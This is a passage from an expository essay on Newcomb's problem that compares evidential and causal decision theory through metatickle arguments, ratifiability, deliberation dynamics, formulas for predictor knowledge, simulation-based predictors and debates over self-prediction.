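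The argument works only if the common cause affects her choice through her beliefs and desires and not, for example, by changing the rule she uses to make decisions. Eells thought that whatever makes a person rational, such as her education, would easily outweigh the common cause's influence on that rule. That is doubtful if the predictor finds out which decision theory people believe in. But a chooser usually also knows which theory she believes in, and can add that to T. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Elliott Sober later defended evidential theory without assuming that a common cause screens off its effects from each other, relying on claims about rational deliberation instead of claims about causes.

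### What Lewis conceded and what he did not

Lewis replied in 1981 that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, the argument works, and a fully rational person cannot face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also cover people who are only partly rational. They might still face one, either because something besides their beliefs and desires influences their choices, or because they cannot tell how strong their beliefs and desires are before they act.

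The smoking example illustrates both if we suppose that the gene also weakens self-control, so that among people with the craving, 95% of those with the gene smoke, compared with 70% of those without it. Then 90% of people with the craving still smoke, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. But a woman who knows she has the craving should now think she has an 84% chance of having the gene if she smokes and a 40% chance if she abstains. Smoking has an evidential value of about −7.4 and abstaining −4, so evidential theory once more favours abstaining.

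The other reason is that the woman may not be sure that what she feels is the craving. If she is only 90% sure, smoking should make her more confident that it is, and abstaining less confident. With the original figures, the probability of the gene is then 79% if she smokes and 45% if she abstains, and abstaining is still ahead by about 2.4. With these payoffs, she would have to be more than 98% sure of the craving before the evidential rule favoured smoking. The experiments in which people reported how they had chosen homes and films give little reason to expect such precise self-knowledge.

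Huttegger answers that every theory of rational choice idealises. Causal decision theory requires a person to weigh all the relevant hypotheses about what causes what, which may also be more than she can manage. He argues that philosophers should compare both theories at their best if they want to find out which is the better guide. He also thinks the assumption of self-knowledge is less demanding than it sounds. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker pointed out that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs. A person may therefore know what she wants without being able to put it into words.

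This is a fair defence of the method, but in the cases that matter here, evidential decision theory requires more self-knowledge than causal decision theory. The causal decision theorist doesn't need to know whether she has the craving, because smoking is better by 1 either way. The evidential decision theorist gets the same answer only if she is nearly certain whether she has it.

### Deciding first and acting afterwards

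Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* is the standard statement of evidential decision theory, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He observed that people act on the beliefs and desires they have when they finish deliberating, and by then they know what they have decided. In the early 1980s he proposed that they make only "ratifiable" decisions. A decision is ratifiable if, supposing the person has finally made it, carrying it out is at least as good as doing anything else.

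The proposal treats a decision and the act that follows as two events, since a person can decide on one box and then, because of a stroke or a slip of the hand, fail to carry out the decision. Suppose the predictor forecasts people's decisions with 90% accuracy, and that any later slip is pure accident. The expected amounts are:

| | She takes one box | She takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She has decided on one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
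| She has decided on both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

An agent's evidence about what is in the opaque box comes from her decision, and nothing she does afterwards adds to it. Once she has decided, she would do better to take both boxes whatever her decision was, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable.

Jeffrey soon gave up the proposal as a general rule. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes the case that changed Jeffrey's mind, which came from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Each serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, and Jeffrey thought both should confess. But each expects the other to think and act as she does, and van Fraassen added that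 anything that stopped one from carrying out a decision would probably stop the other too. A prisoner who has decided to confess would then see her own unexpected silence as a sign that the other will also stay silent. She would expect about one year in prison if she failed to confess and about four if she did confess, so confessing is not ratifiable.

Sobel finds the story hard to believe, because whatever interferes would have to stop both prisoners without changing either one's mind, and two people rarely have strokes at the same time. But Jeffrey offered a general rule, so one possible case is enough to refute it.

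### When thinking about the choice changes its value

Eells and Jeffrey described the state a person reaches at the end of deliberation, but said little about how she gets there. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled that process. The chooser assigns a probability to her taking both boxes. That probability is evidence about what the predictor did, so it affects how good each act looks to her, which in turn affects what she expects to do. She repeats these steps until nothing changes.

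Let M mean that the million is in the opaque box, and call P(M | one box) − P(M | both boxes) the gap. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when the gap is above 0.001, because the sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the gap starts at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In Skyrms's model, the probability that she will take both boxes falls while the gap is above 0.001 and rises while it is below. If the gap stayed at 0.8, she would become steadily surer that she would take one box.

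But if Eells and Jeffrey are right, the gap should shrink as she learns about her own inclinations. Skyrms assumed that it falls smoothly towards zero as she becomes certain of either choice. Jeffrey's *Decision* illustrates this with a model in which her choice and the forecast are separate draws from one urn, which holds tickets marked "1" and "2" in unknown proportions. At first she thinks every proportion equally likely. If she draws a "1", the chance that the predictor drew a "1" is 2/3, and if she draws a "2", it is 1/3, so the gap is 1/3. As she becomes confident that nearly all the tickets are marked "1", she learns less and less about the predictor's draw from her own. By the time she is 99.9% sure of drawing a "1", the gap has fallen to 0.001.

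If she follows Skyrms's rule with the gaps from this urn, she moves as follows:

| Current probability of taking both boxes | Gap | Act that looks better | Her probability of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Below 0.001 | Both boxes | Rises |
| Between 0.1% and 99.9% | Above 0.001 | One box | Falls |
| Above 99.9% | Below 0.001 | Both boxes | Rises to 100% |

Her deliberation can therefore end in two ways. If she was almost certain from the start that she would take both boxes, she becomes completely certain. From almost any other starting point, she ends up 99.9% sure that she will take one box. She can't become any surer, because two-boxing would then look better. In Skyrms's words, she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The two acts have the same value at this point, so evidential decision theory permits either. Causal decision theory still forbids one-boxing,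 so the two theories do not agree after all.

Eells replied in 1984 that people also feel some urgency to act. As the moment of choice approaches, they avoid being undecided, and he argued that this would lead an evidential decision theorist to take both boxes. Huttegger objects that how much someone dislikes being undecided is not part of the beliefs and preferences that evidential decision theory works with, so Eells has proposed a new theory. Huttegger also finds it unclear why urgency alone should lead the theorist to take both boxes rather than one, especially when she is already almost sure of taking one.

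### A link that keeps fading

Huttegger changes a different assumption. Skyrms tied the gap to how certain the chooser is about what she will do, so she stops deliberating as soon as the two acts look equally good. But she may still be learning about her own inclinations at that point. As long as the gap is not zero, her act would give her evidence about the box that she has not yet taken into account, and Huttegger sees no reason for a rational person to stop there.

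In his model, as in Skyrms's, her probability of choosing whichever act currently looks better rises. At the same time, the gap between P(M | one box) and P(M | both boxes) keeps closing, whatever she currently expects to do. The larger probability falls and the smaller one rises, and once they are equal, they stay equal.

Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves every minute. It stays above 0.001 for more than nine minutes, and during that time she leans further towards one box. After ten minutes it is 0.8 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.0008. Two-boxing now looks better, and it continues to look better because the gap keeps shrinking. Her probability of taking both boxes therefore stops falling and rises to 100%. This happens whatever the rate of halving and wherever she starts, though in some versions of the model a person who starts out certain of taking one box never moves. If the gap had been in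 the other direction, making two-boxing a sign of the million, two-boxing would have looked better from the beginning.

The result depends on how long she thinks. If she has to choose after five minutes, the gap is still 0.025 and the expected payoff from one-boxing is $24,000 higher. Huttegger describes an ideal deliberator who can continue until she has nothing more to learn, but an evidential decision theorist in a hurry could still take one box.

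How likely she ends up thinking the million is also depends on the version of the model. In a simple version, where the two probabilities always add up to 1, she ends up thinking there is an even chance of it. In another, she becomes convinced that the box is empty as she becomes sure of taking both. As Khan points out, this affects only how lucky she thinks she is, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 at whatever value the two probabilities become equal.

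### Acting with integrity

Huttegger expects the gap to close completely for someone who acts with what he calls "integrity", meaning that only her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts as correct determine her choice. If she believes something else also influences her, such as a habit she cannot detect, her act may still be evidence about the prediction even when she knows her beliefs and desires completely. A predictor who knows more than she does about how she makes decisions could exploit such an influence.

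The gap has to close almost completely for her to take both boxes, because with the usual prizes the evidential rule favours one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If she has learned everything she can about herself and still gives the predictor a 51% chance of being right, whichever act she chooses, she should take one box.

Huttegger sees this as a comparatively minor limit, because someone without integrity is in an odd position whichever theory she follows. She sees her own choice partly as an outside observer would, as something that happens to her for reasons she does not know. A causal decision theorist in this position will still take both boxes, but in Huttegger's view she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons". A defender of causal theory need not accept that. Her reason for taking both boxes is that they contain $1,000 more than one, and that is a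 good reason even if some hidden habit also moved her hand. Huttegger's condition is also close to what Lewis had conceded in 1981, when he agreed that the two theories coincide for people who are moved only by beliefs and desires that they fully know. (Frank Ramsey had made the bolder claim that a person's present choice is never evidence, for her, about the past.)

In *Decision*, Jeffrey goes further with the same kind of case and doubts that Newcomb problems are decisions at all. His example is about smokers who believe Fisher's hypothesis. Those with the bad version of the gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. For those with the good version, the chances are 50% and 1%. If a smoker thinks he has a 30% chance of having the bad version, his risk of cancer is 9.3% if he continues and 2.5% if he quits. But his genes have already fixed the odds that he will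 quit, so Jeffrey thinks the smoker is not making up his mind but "trying to discover how it is already made up".

Jeffrey allows that this may be equally true of ordinary deliberation, since people who ask themselves what they really want are often trying to find out what kind of person they are. That makes it hard to dismiss Newcomb problems for this reason alone. A 90% chance of smoking may only describe how such people's deliberations usually turn out, and each of them would still have to deliberate. Jeffrey finds the smoker's case peculiar because what the smoker would discover about himself also bears directly on whether he will get cancer. In ordinary decisions, a person's character affects the result only through what he does.

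### When neither act is better in every case

Two-boxing is better than one-boxing whatever the predictor did, so it doesn't matter what a chooser believes about the box once her act is no longer evidence about it. In other problems, such beliefs matter a great deal. Sobel's example is a man in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He believes that the cinema flashes the word "POPCORN" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, exactly when there is some left. He also believes that he is suggestible enough to go and buy some if and only if he has seen the word. Going would therefore be a sign that there is popcorn.

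The man should stay in his seat. But the evidential rule favours going, so he expects to go. This makes him more confident that there is popcorn, which makes going look better still. In the end he may be almost certain that there is popcorn whether or not he goes. His act is then no longer evidence about the popcorn, as Eells wanted, but he still makes a pointless trip to the lobby. Sobel concludes that the metatickle defence cannot work in general. He also argues that ratifiability can fail here, even on natural assumptions about how the man might fail to carry out a decision.

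A defender of Eells could reply that this man does not know himself very well. If he remembered that a calculation had led him to favour going, he would not take his inclination as a sign of a hidden message and would still think the popcorn had sold out. But Eells's defence then requires both that the link fades and that the chooser ends up with the right beliefs once it is gone.

The same issue arises in Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper adapted from an old story in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that their appointment was always there. Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier from reliable predictions, so whichever city the man expects to choose, he has reason to think Death will be there.

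On the causal rule, the man should go to Aleppo while he thinks Death is more likely to be in Damascus. But as he becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo, he expects Death there, so Damascus looks better. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) explains that he may change his mind several times but, under plausible assumptions, will settle on an even chance of going to each city. The cities then look equally good, and he has to break the tie. He could toss a coin, unless the story is changed so that Death punishes people who do.

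Armendt uses the same reasoning to answer the philosopher Andy Egan's well-known objection to causal decision theory. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but she knows that most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. At first she doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion. If she puts her chance of hitting at 80%, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so causal theory favours shooting. Egan thinks shooting would obviously be irrational, and concludes that the theory is wrong. Armendt replies that once Mary finds herself leaning towards shooting, she has new evidence that she has the lesion. If her chance of hitting falls to 30%, shooting is worth −4, and causal theory then favours not shooting. Armendt accepts that shooting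 was the right recommendation given her earlier beliefs, but says she should act on the beliefs she has when she chooses.

Khan asks whether Huttegger's model also brings the two theories together in Death in Damascus. In her version, the traveller is called Tereza, survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing costs 1:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
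| She flees to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f the probability that he is there given that she flees. The evidential values are:

V(stay) = 10 × s

V(flee) = 9 × (1 − f) − 1 × f = 9 − 10 × f

Staying is better when s + f is more than 0.9, and fleeing is better when it is less. Closing the gap between the two probabilities need not settle this choice, because they can be nearly equal and have almost any sum. It did settle the choice in Newcomb's problem, which depended on the difference between two probabilities.

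Suppose Death predicts either choice with 99% accuracy, so that s is 0.01 and f is 0.99. Khan thinks the gap would most plausibly close by both moving the same distance and meeting at their average, here 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so Tereza stays. If Death's predictions were only 80% accurate for people who flee, f would start at 0.8 and the two would meet at 0.405. Staying would then be worth 4.05 and fleeing 4.95, so she would flee. Because s and f move the same distance toward each other, their sum never changes, and her choice depends entirely on their starting values.

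If s and f can meet elsewhere, the same starting point can lead to either city. If Death is 99% accurate, s could rise until both are 0.99, and Tereza should stay. Or f could fall until both are 0.01, and she should flee. Khan considers such one-sided changes unreasonable, because both starting figures reflect how reliable Death is. But self-knowledge could plausibly produce them. If Tereza discovered that she was the kind of person whom Death expects to flee, she would think he was in Aleppo whatever she did next, so she would stay. If she discovered that she was the kind he expects to stay, she would flee. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, she would take both boxes whatever she discovered about herself.

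The causal deliberator in Khan's comparison does not choose either city outright. She is torn between them when she thinks there is a 45% chance that Death is in Aleppo. If Death is 99% accurate whatever she does, she reaches that point when her probability of fleeing is also about 45%. Huttegger's model could lead an evidential deliberator to the same state, but only if her probability of fleeing and the two conditional probabilities all reached exactly the right values together. Khan reasonably considers this forced and concludes that the metatickle approach has not reconciled the two theories in general.

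That conclusion depends partly on Khan letting the link between act and prediction fade for the evidential deliberator while keeping it fixed for the causal one. If self-knowledge weakens the link, it should do so for both. A causal deliberator who learned as much about herself would also stop treating her choice as a sign of where Death is, and would no longer be torn between the cities. If the link faded in the same way for both deliberators, they would end with the same beliefs about where Death is and go to the same city, though which city would still depend on how the link faded.

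## Choosing when the predictor knows more about you than you do

Eells and Huttegger expected that as a chooser learns about herself, the probability of the million given that she takes one box would move closer to its probability given that she takes both. The gap between the two at any moment depends on how much the predictor knows about her that she doesn't, and Hoang found an exact formula for the gap with one kind of predictor.

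### How much more the predictor has to know

Hoang changes the standard problem slightly. The predictor assigns a probability, ω, to the chooser taking one box, then puts the million in the opaque box with that probability. If ω is 70%, the box has a 70% chance of being full. The predictor started with the same beliefs as the chooser, has all her evidence and more, and reasons correctly from it. She knows this but doesn't know ω.

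Let p be her own probability that she will take one box. Let s² be the variance she expects in the forecast, which is the average squared distance of the possible values of ω from their mean. As before, M means that the million is in the opaque box.

If she learned the forecast ω, she should adopt it as her own probability of taking one box, because it is based on everything she knows and more. So her expected value for ω must equal p, her current probability of taking one box. Since the box is full with probability ω, her overall probability that it is full (M) is also p.

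For any given ω, the coin has no connection with her choice. The probability that she takes one box *and* the million is there is therefore ω × ω. The average of ω² is p² + s², and dividing by the probability that she takes one box gives

P(M | one box) = (p² + s²) / p = p + s²/p

Similarly, the probability that she takes both boxes and the million is there is ω × (1 − ω), which averages p − p² − s². Dividing by the probability that she takes both gives

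P(M | both boxes) = (p − p² − s²) / (1 − p) = p − s²/(1 − p)

(The last printed line of Hoang's proof has a 1 where the first p should be. This is only a slip, since the result he states and goes on to use is the correct one.)

Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the gap:

s²/p + s²/(1 − p) = s² / (p(1 − p))

Taking one box gives up the sure prize r and raises the expected contents of the opaque box by the hidden prize R times the gap. One-boxing therefore has at least as high an evidential value exactly when

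r/R ≤ s² / (p(1 − p))

If taking one box counts as 1 and taking both counts as 0, p(1 − p) is the variance of her choice. The right-hand side is therefore the share of her uncertainty about her own choice that the predictor's extra evidence would remove on average.

With the usual prizes, this share only has to be a thousandth. If p is 1/2, s² must be at least 0.00025, so the standard deviation must be at least about 1.6 percentage points. If she thinks the forecast is equally likely to be 48.4% or 51.6%, one-boxing is worth $24 more than two-boxing. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, one-boxing is worth $980,200 and two-boxing $20,800.

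If the predictor has the same evidence as she does, its forecast must be p, so s² is 0 and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 however large the hidden prize is. Hoang also proves that giving the predictor more evidence never reduces the variance she should expect. So the more she thinks it knows, the better one-boxing looks on the evidential rule.

The formula requires a predictor who knows everything the chooser knows, and no human observer is in that position. A psychologist might know how thousands of people chose but not what the chooser is thinking now. Hoang expects the same pattern to hold when the predictor and the chooser each have evidence the other lacks, but he doesn't prove it. He suggests that the pattern depends on the forecast remaining strongly correlated with the chooser's decision given everything she knows. An ordinary person might be able to make such a forecast, such as a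 philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students and can guess what the current ones will do, which is Hoang's example.

### A predictor that people could build

Many philosophers have doubted that anyone could face Newcomb's problem. In 2014 Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, called even a version with a predictor who is right only 90% of the time science fiction. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez asked for a fully described case in which a rational person would have the probabilities the problem requires. In an August 2026 article, Neal tries to provide one that requires only present technology.

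Neal's predictor sorts people into categories. It might record whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 cm and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Those four facts give 16 categories. The predictor then needs to know how often people in each category take one box. Asking them is unreliable, because people may act differently when the money is real. So the predictor first has to run an experiment, which would be expensive and dishonest but possible. It tricks a sample of people into believing that they face a predictor of some stated accuracy, and watches what they do. If their choices are not predictable enough to make the stated accuracy true, it tries again with a lower figure.

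A predictor that forecasts the majority choice in each category would usually be right more often for one kind of chooser than for the other. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to one in which 55% do. Forecasting this way would be right for 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To equalise the two rates, the predictor can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right for 77.0% of each group.

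Whether a participant faces Newcomb's problem depends on what she knows. If, like Cassandra's philosophy student, she knows her own category and how the predictor treats it, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice. If she knows how the predictor treats every category but has no idea which is hers, her choice is evidence about her category. Neal shows that she should then trust the forecast exactly as much as its overall record warrants. It is hard to imagine a participant not knowing her category if it is based on age or height, but easy if it is based on brain volume or gene variants.

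There is an intermediate case, in which she knows her category but not how its members tend to choose. Her own choice is then a small sample of their behaviour. Neal calculated how far she should trust a predictor that is right 70% of the time overall, if she began with no idea how common one-boxing was in any category:

| What she knows about herself | Her probability that the forecast is right |
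|---|---|
| She is in one of two equally large categories | 70.0% |
| She is in a category with 60% of the population | 72.7% |
| She is in a category with 40% | 66.0% |
| She is in a category with 80% | 71.7% |
| She is in a category with 20% | 63.1% |

The figures are the same whichever choice she makes. They are lower for the smaller categories because a good overall record depends mostly on the larger ones.

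A participant also knows things about herself that the predictor never recorded, such as whether she has read Nozick's article or has a headache. Neal repeated the calculation with such a trait. When the predictor's two categories were equally large and only 20% of people shared her trait, her trust in the forecast fell to about 56%. Someone who thinks of a clever new argument for taking two boxes might likewise doubt that a predictor who knows only her category could have foreseen it. Neal suggests the predictor could reduce such doubts by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that her unusual trait might be common within her category.

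In Neal's terms, most of these people do not quite face Newcomb's problem, because their trust in the forecast differs from its overall record. But the two decision theories can still disagree about what they should do. In his most lopsided example, a participant in the smaller category starts with definite opinions about how each category tends to choose. She should give the forecast a 76.9% chance of being right if she takes one box and only 28.7% if she takes both. The average of these figures, 52.8%, is still above the 50.05% threshold in Lewis's test. The evidential value of taking one box is $769,000, compared with $714,000 for taking both.

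### Being fairly sure of one's own group

A simpler example, with invented figures, shows how much a person has to know about herself before the disagreement ends. Suppose the teacher takes part in a study with two groups of equal size, and 80% of the first group take one box, compared with 20% of the second. The predictor knows which group each participant is in and predicts that they will choose as most of their group does. So everyone in the first group has a full box, and everyone in the second has an empty one.

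If the teacher has no idea which group she is in, taking one box makes it 80% likely that she is in the first, and taking both makes it 20% likely. The evidential values are:

V(one box) = 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000

V(both boxes) = 0.2 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $201,000

Now let c be her confidence, before she chooses, that she is in the first group. By Bayes' rule,

P(first group | one box) = 0.8c / (0.8c + 0.2(1 − c))

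P(first group | both boxes) = 0.2c / (0.2c + 0.8(1 − c))

If she is 90% confident, these are 97.3% and 69.2%. Her choice is weaker evidence than before, but one-boxing is still ahead by almost $280,000:

| Confidence that she is in the first group | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| 90% | $972,973 | $693,308 |
| 99% | $997,481 | $962,165 |
| 99.9% | $999,750 | $997,012 |
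| 99.98% | $999,950 | $1,000,200 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The evidential rule changes its recommendation when she is about 99.97% confident of which group she is in. The threshold is the same for both groups because the gap between the two probabilities is the same. It is this high because the hidden prize is a thousand times the sure one. If the hidden prize were $10,000, the threshold would be about 97%.

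She could easily be that sure of her group if it depended on her age, but probably not if it depended on how she tends to reason. Examining her desires would not help much, because everyone who faces Newcomb's problem is assumed to want only money and to know the same facts about the boxes. As Neal points out, people who choose differently must then be following different decision rules, or applying the same rule more or less well. In his metatickle argument, Eells sets this possibility aside for rational people, and Neal replies that decades of debate about Newcomb's problem show how many careful people get decision theory wrong.

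### Poorer on average but richer in each group

A causal decision theorist can accept all these probabilities and still take both boxes. Hoang's phrase "counterfactually prefers" means only that an option has the higher expected reward given that the person chooses it. Causal theorists deny that this measures what would happen if she chose differently. On the causal rule, taking both boxes is better by r, however much the predictor knows.

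If 1,000 people take part in the teacher's study, they can expect these results:

| | People who take one box | People who take both |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 400 people, $1,000,000 each | 100 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Second group | 100 people, $0 each | 400 people, $1,000 each |
| Average | $800,000 | $201,000 |

One-boxers are far richer on average, but within each group two-boxers are $1,000 richer. An evidential theorist goes by the averages, while a causal theorist replies, as before, that one-boxers and two-boxers mostly faced different boxes.

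Neal makes the causal argument with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. Suppose all adults in Toronto could take part, and everyone knows that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box. The predictor fills every opaque box if the figure is 80% and leaves them all empty if it is 20%. A typical Torontonian who takes one box has reason to think that most others would too, so the evidential values are again $800,000 and $201,000. But one-boxers in Toronto can't argue that they end up richer than two-boxers, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents and two-boxers get an extra $1,000.

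Neal offers this as a step from cases about smoking to the standard problem. Nearly everyone agrees that a person should smoke if a craving to smoke and a later cancer merely share a cause. He then imagines that everyone has the same desire to smoke and that the cause works by making people more likely to adopt a rule that tells them to smoke. People can no longer tell from a craving whether they have the cause, but Neal thinks they should still smoke. He sees no good point at which to start recommending the opposite choice as we move from this case to the impersonal problem and then to the standard one. An evidential theorist can answer that the recommendation should change at the first step, between the original smoking case and the new one. On her theory, the original smokers were right to smoke because they could detect their craving, and the new ones have no such craving to detect.

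In 2010 the philosopher John Pollock gave another argument, based on what people would do with more information. He imagined that the predictor relies on a gene, and that the chooser can take a test to find out which version she has. Whatever the result, she would then take both boxes, so Pollock concluded that she should take both without the test. Ahmed objected that she faces a different choice before the test, when her act is still a sign of what is in the box. He argued that assuming this difference doesn't matter begs the question against evidential theory.

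In a similar case about smoking, Neal suggests that an evidential theorist would pay for a test and then smoke whatever it showed, which he considers clearly irrational. With the teacher's figures, however, she would refuse a test even if it were free, for the same reason that she would pay to keep the opaque box shut. If she learns her group, she will take both boxes and can expect

½ × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

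She expects $800,000 if she takes one box without finding out. Ahmed's reply makes this refusal consistent with her theory.

Neal suspects that people resist the causal argument because real common causes are hard to picture. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which church they attend and which books they have read. A predictor there is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it has seen the library's records or everyone's bowling scores. A resident can only guess which of these differences matters, or how. Neal argues that she would take both boxes if she knew the whole causal story, whichever story it was, so she should take both without knowing which is true. Ahmed would make the same objection to this as to Pollock's test.

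### When the predictor has to simulate the chooser

A predictor that sorts people into categories can be fairly accurate, but Neal doubts that it could ever be right 99.99% of the time. Someone's choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or on whether her pencil breaks halfway through a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts and surroundings. No one can do this now, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, though a rougher one might be good enough to predict most people's choices.

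Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation of the chooser would then be conscious, and would believe that it was sitting in front of two real boxes. While she is deciding, the chooser therefore can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put the million in the real box. She gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, and Neal assumes that even as a simulation she would want the real person to have the money. On the causal rule, the advantage of taking one box is

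½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

This does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. The evidential advantage is $999,000 times the accuracy, so both theories recommend taking one box. A reader who replied to Neal's article online agreed about the causal theory and noted an overlap with existing work on games with imperfect recall.

Neal concludes that one-boxing is right when the predictor is nearly perfect, and that this does not support evidential theory. In every version that people could carry out, he would take both boxes. His first conclusion depends on assumptions a critic could reject. If a simulation would care only about itself, its choice has no effect on anything it wants, and the two theories disagree as usual. If simulations are not conscious, a chooser can be sure she is the real person, and Neal would treat the predictor like one that uses categories. A critic could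 also say that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the chooser can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

If the simulations are imperfect, the predictor might run three of them and predict the majority choice. Neal calculates that the chooser then does best to take one box with a probability of about 99.98% and otherwise take both. On average, this earns her eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but that there is any gain counts against the idea that a person and her simulations must be treated as one chooser who always makes the same choice.

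Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2018, also favours taking one box when the predictor simulates the chooser. Under this theory, she should choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is used, including inside the predictor. The theory's recommendation is less clear when the predictor only looks up her category and runs nothing like her decision procedure. Neal argues that if it recommends taking both boxes in that case, its supporters can no longer criticise causal theorists for ending up poor.

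### A choice one can expect to get wrong

Hoang also describes a problem in which a predictor needs no more evidence than the chooser has. There are n closed boxes, one of which contains a prize, and the chooser may take only one. The predictor knows how likely the chooser thinks she is to take each box. At least one of these probabilities must be 1/n or less, since they add up to 1. The predictor puts the prize in the first box whose probability is 1/n or less.

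Suppose there are three boxes, and she gives herself a 50% chance of taking the first, 30% of taking the second and 20% of taking the third. The prize is in the second box, because it is the first box she gives a probability of no more than a third. She knows the rule, so she can work out where the prize is, but she still thinks there is a 70% chance that she will take a different box. In general, anyone who faces this problem with n boxes must expect to choose wrongly with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n.

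Taking the second box seems right only until she becomes confident that she will take it. Her probability of taking it then rises above a third, and the prize is no longer there. This result depends on the predictor knowing her probabilities at the time she chooses. If it had used yesterday's, she could change her mind today and collect the prize.

The theorem does not favour either decision theory, because someone who knows where the prize is should take that box under both. Hoang concludes that no method of choosing can guarantee that a person will take the option she expects to be best. He distinguishes the part of a person that forms beliefs from the part that chooses, and the first may foresee that the second will choose wrongly. AIXI, an idealised artificial agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed, avoids the problem only because its rewards, by definition, cannot depend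 on how likely it thinks it is to take a given action. Anyone else facing Hoang's problem can do no better than be equally likely to take each box, which gives a 1 in n chance of the prize.

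## Whether you can predict a choice while you are making it

Hoang's formula uses the chooser's own probability of taking one box, and Skyrms's model of deliberation starts from the same probability. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that a person should not have such a probability while she is still choosing. Levi's slogan is that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd for a person to have probabilities for things "which are under his control".

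The claim is only about a person predicting the choice she is making now. Other people may predict that choice, and she may predict what she will choose next week. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises a separate possibility, that even an outsider with full information cannot always predict what a free agent will do. For example, a contrary person might hear the prediction and do the opposite. Newcomb's predictor avoids that problem by keeping the prediction hidden.

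### Betting on one's own choice

Decision theorists often measure probabilities with bets. If a woman would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, her probability for rain is 70%. This works because buying the ticket doesn't affect the weather.

Suppose the teacher slightly prefers the city job, and a friend offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she takes that job. She should buy the ticket at any price below $100, because she can take the job and collect. Confidence is usually measured by the highest price a person should pay for such a ticket. By that measure, she is certain that she will take the city job, even if she is still thinking it over.

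Bets on the option she likes less fail in a different way. Suppose one ticket costs $60 and pays $100 if she takes the village job, and another costs $1,000 and pays $1,040. If the tickets paid out on rain instead, she would need to think rain more than 60% likely to buy the first and more than 96% likely to buy the second. But she can make either ticket pay by taking the village job, and either would leave her $40 better off. As Spohn pointed out, she will accept such a bet if the gain is large enough to make the village job her first choice, and refuse it otherwise. The odds make no difference, so her answer reflects how strongly she prefers the city job rather than how likely she is to take it.

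Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, also concludes that she should give her options no probabilities at all. If her betting odds were her probabilities, she would be certain that she would choose whatever she thought best. But Levi holds that a person who is deliberating must regard every option as a serious possibility. The village job would then no longer be an option, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He argues that the probabilities would be useless to her in deciding, but does not say that having them would be a contradiction.

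Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that someone who doubted she would go through with the act might be wary of buying the ticket. Levi answered that "buy the ticket and take the job" is one of her options, so she can choose it if she is in control. If she isn't in control, she is predicting rather than deliberating.

Rabinowicz also rejects the premise that a probability is the same as a betting rate, and this reply is harder to answer. When the offer of a bet changes how likely an event is, the bet stops measuring the event's probability, but the event can still have one. James Joyce likewise thinks that probabilities for one's own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent. Hájek writes in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that he is highly confident he will fall asleep tonight, but that he would probably lie awake in a panic if a bet would pay him a million dollars for falling asleep.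 It doesn't follow that he had no opinion before the bet was offered.

Hájek rejects Levi's other premises too. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not yet have worked out which option is best. And an option she is sure she will not take is still open to her, since a diner who has settled on red wine can still order white.

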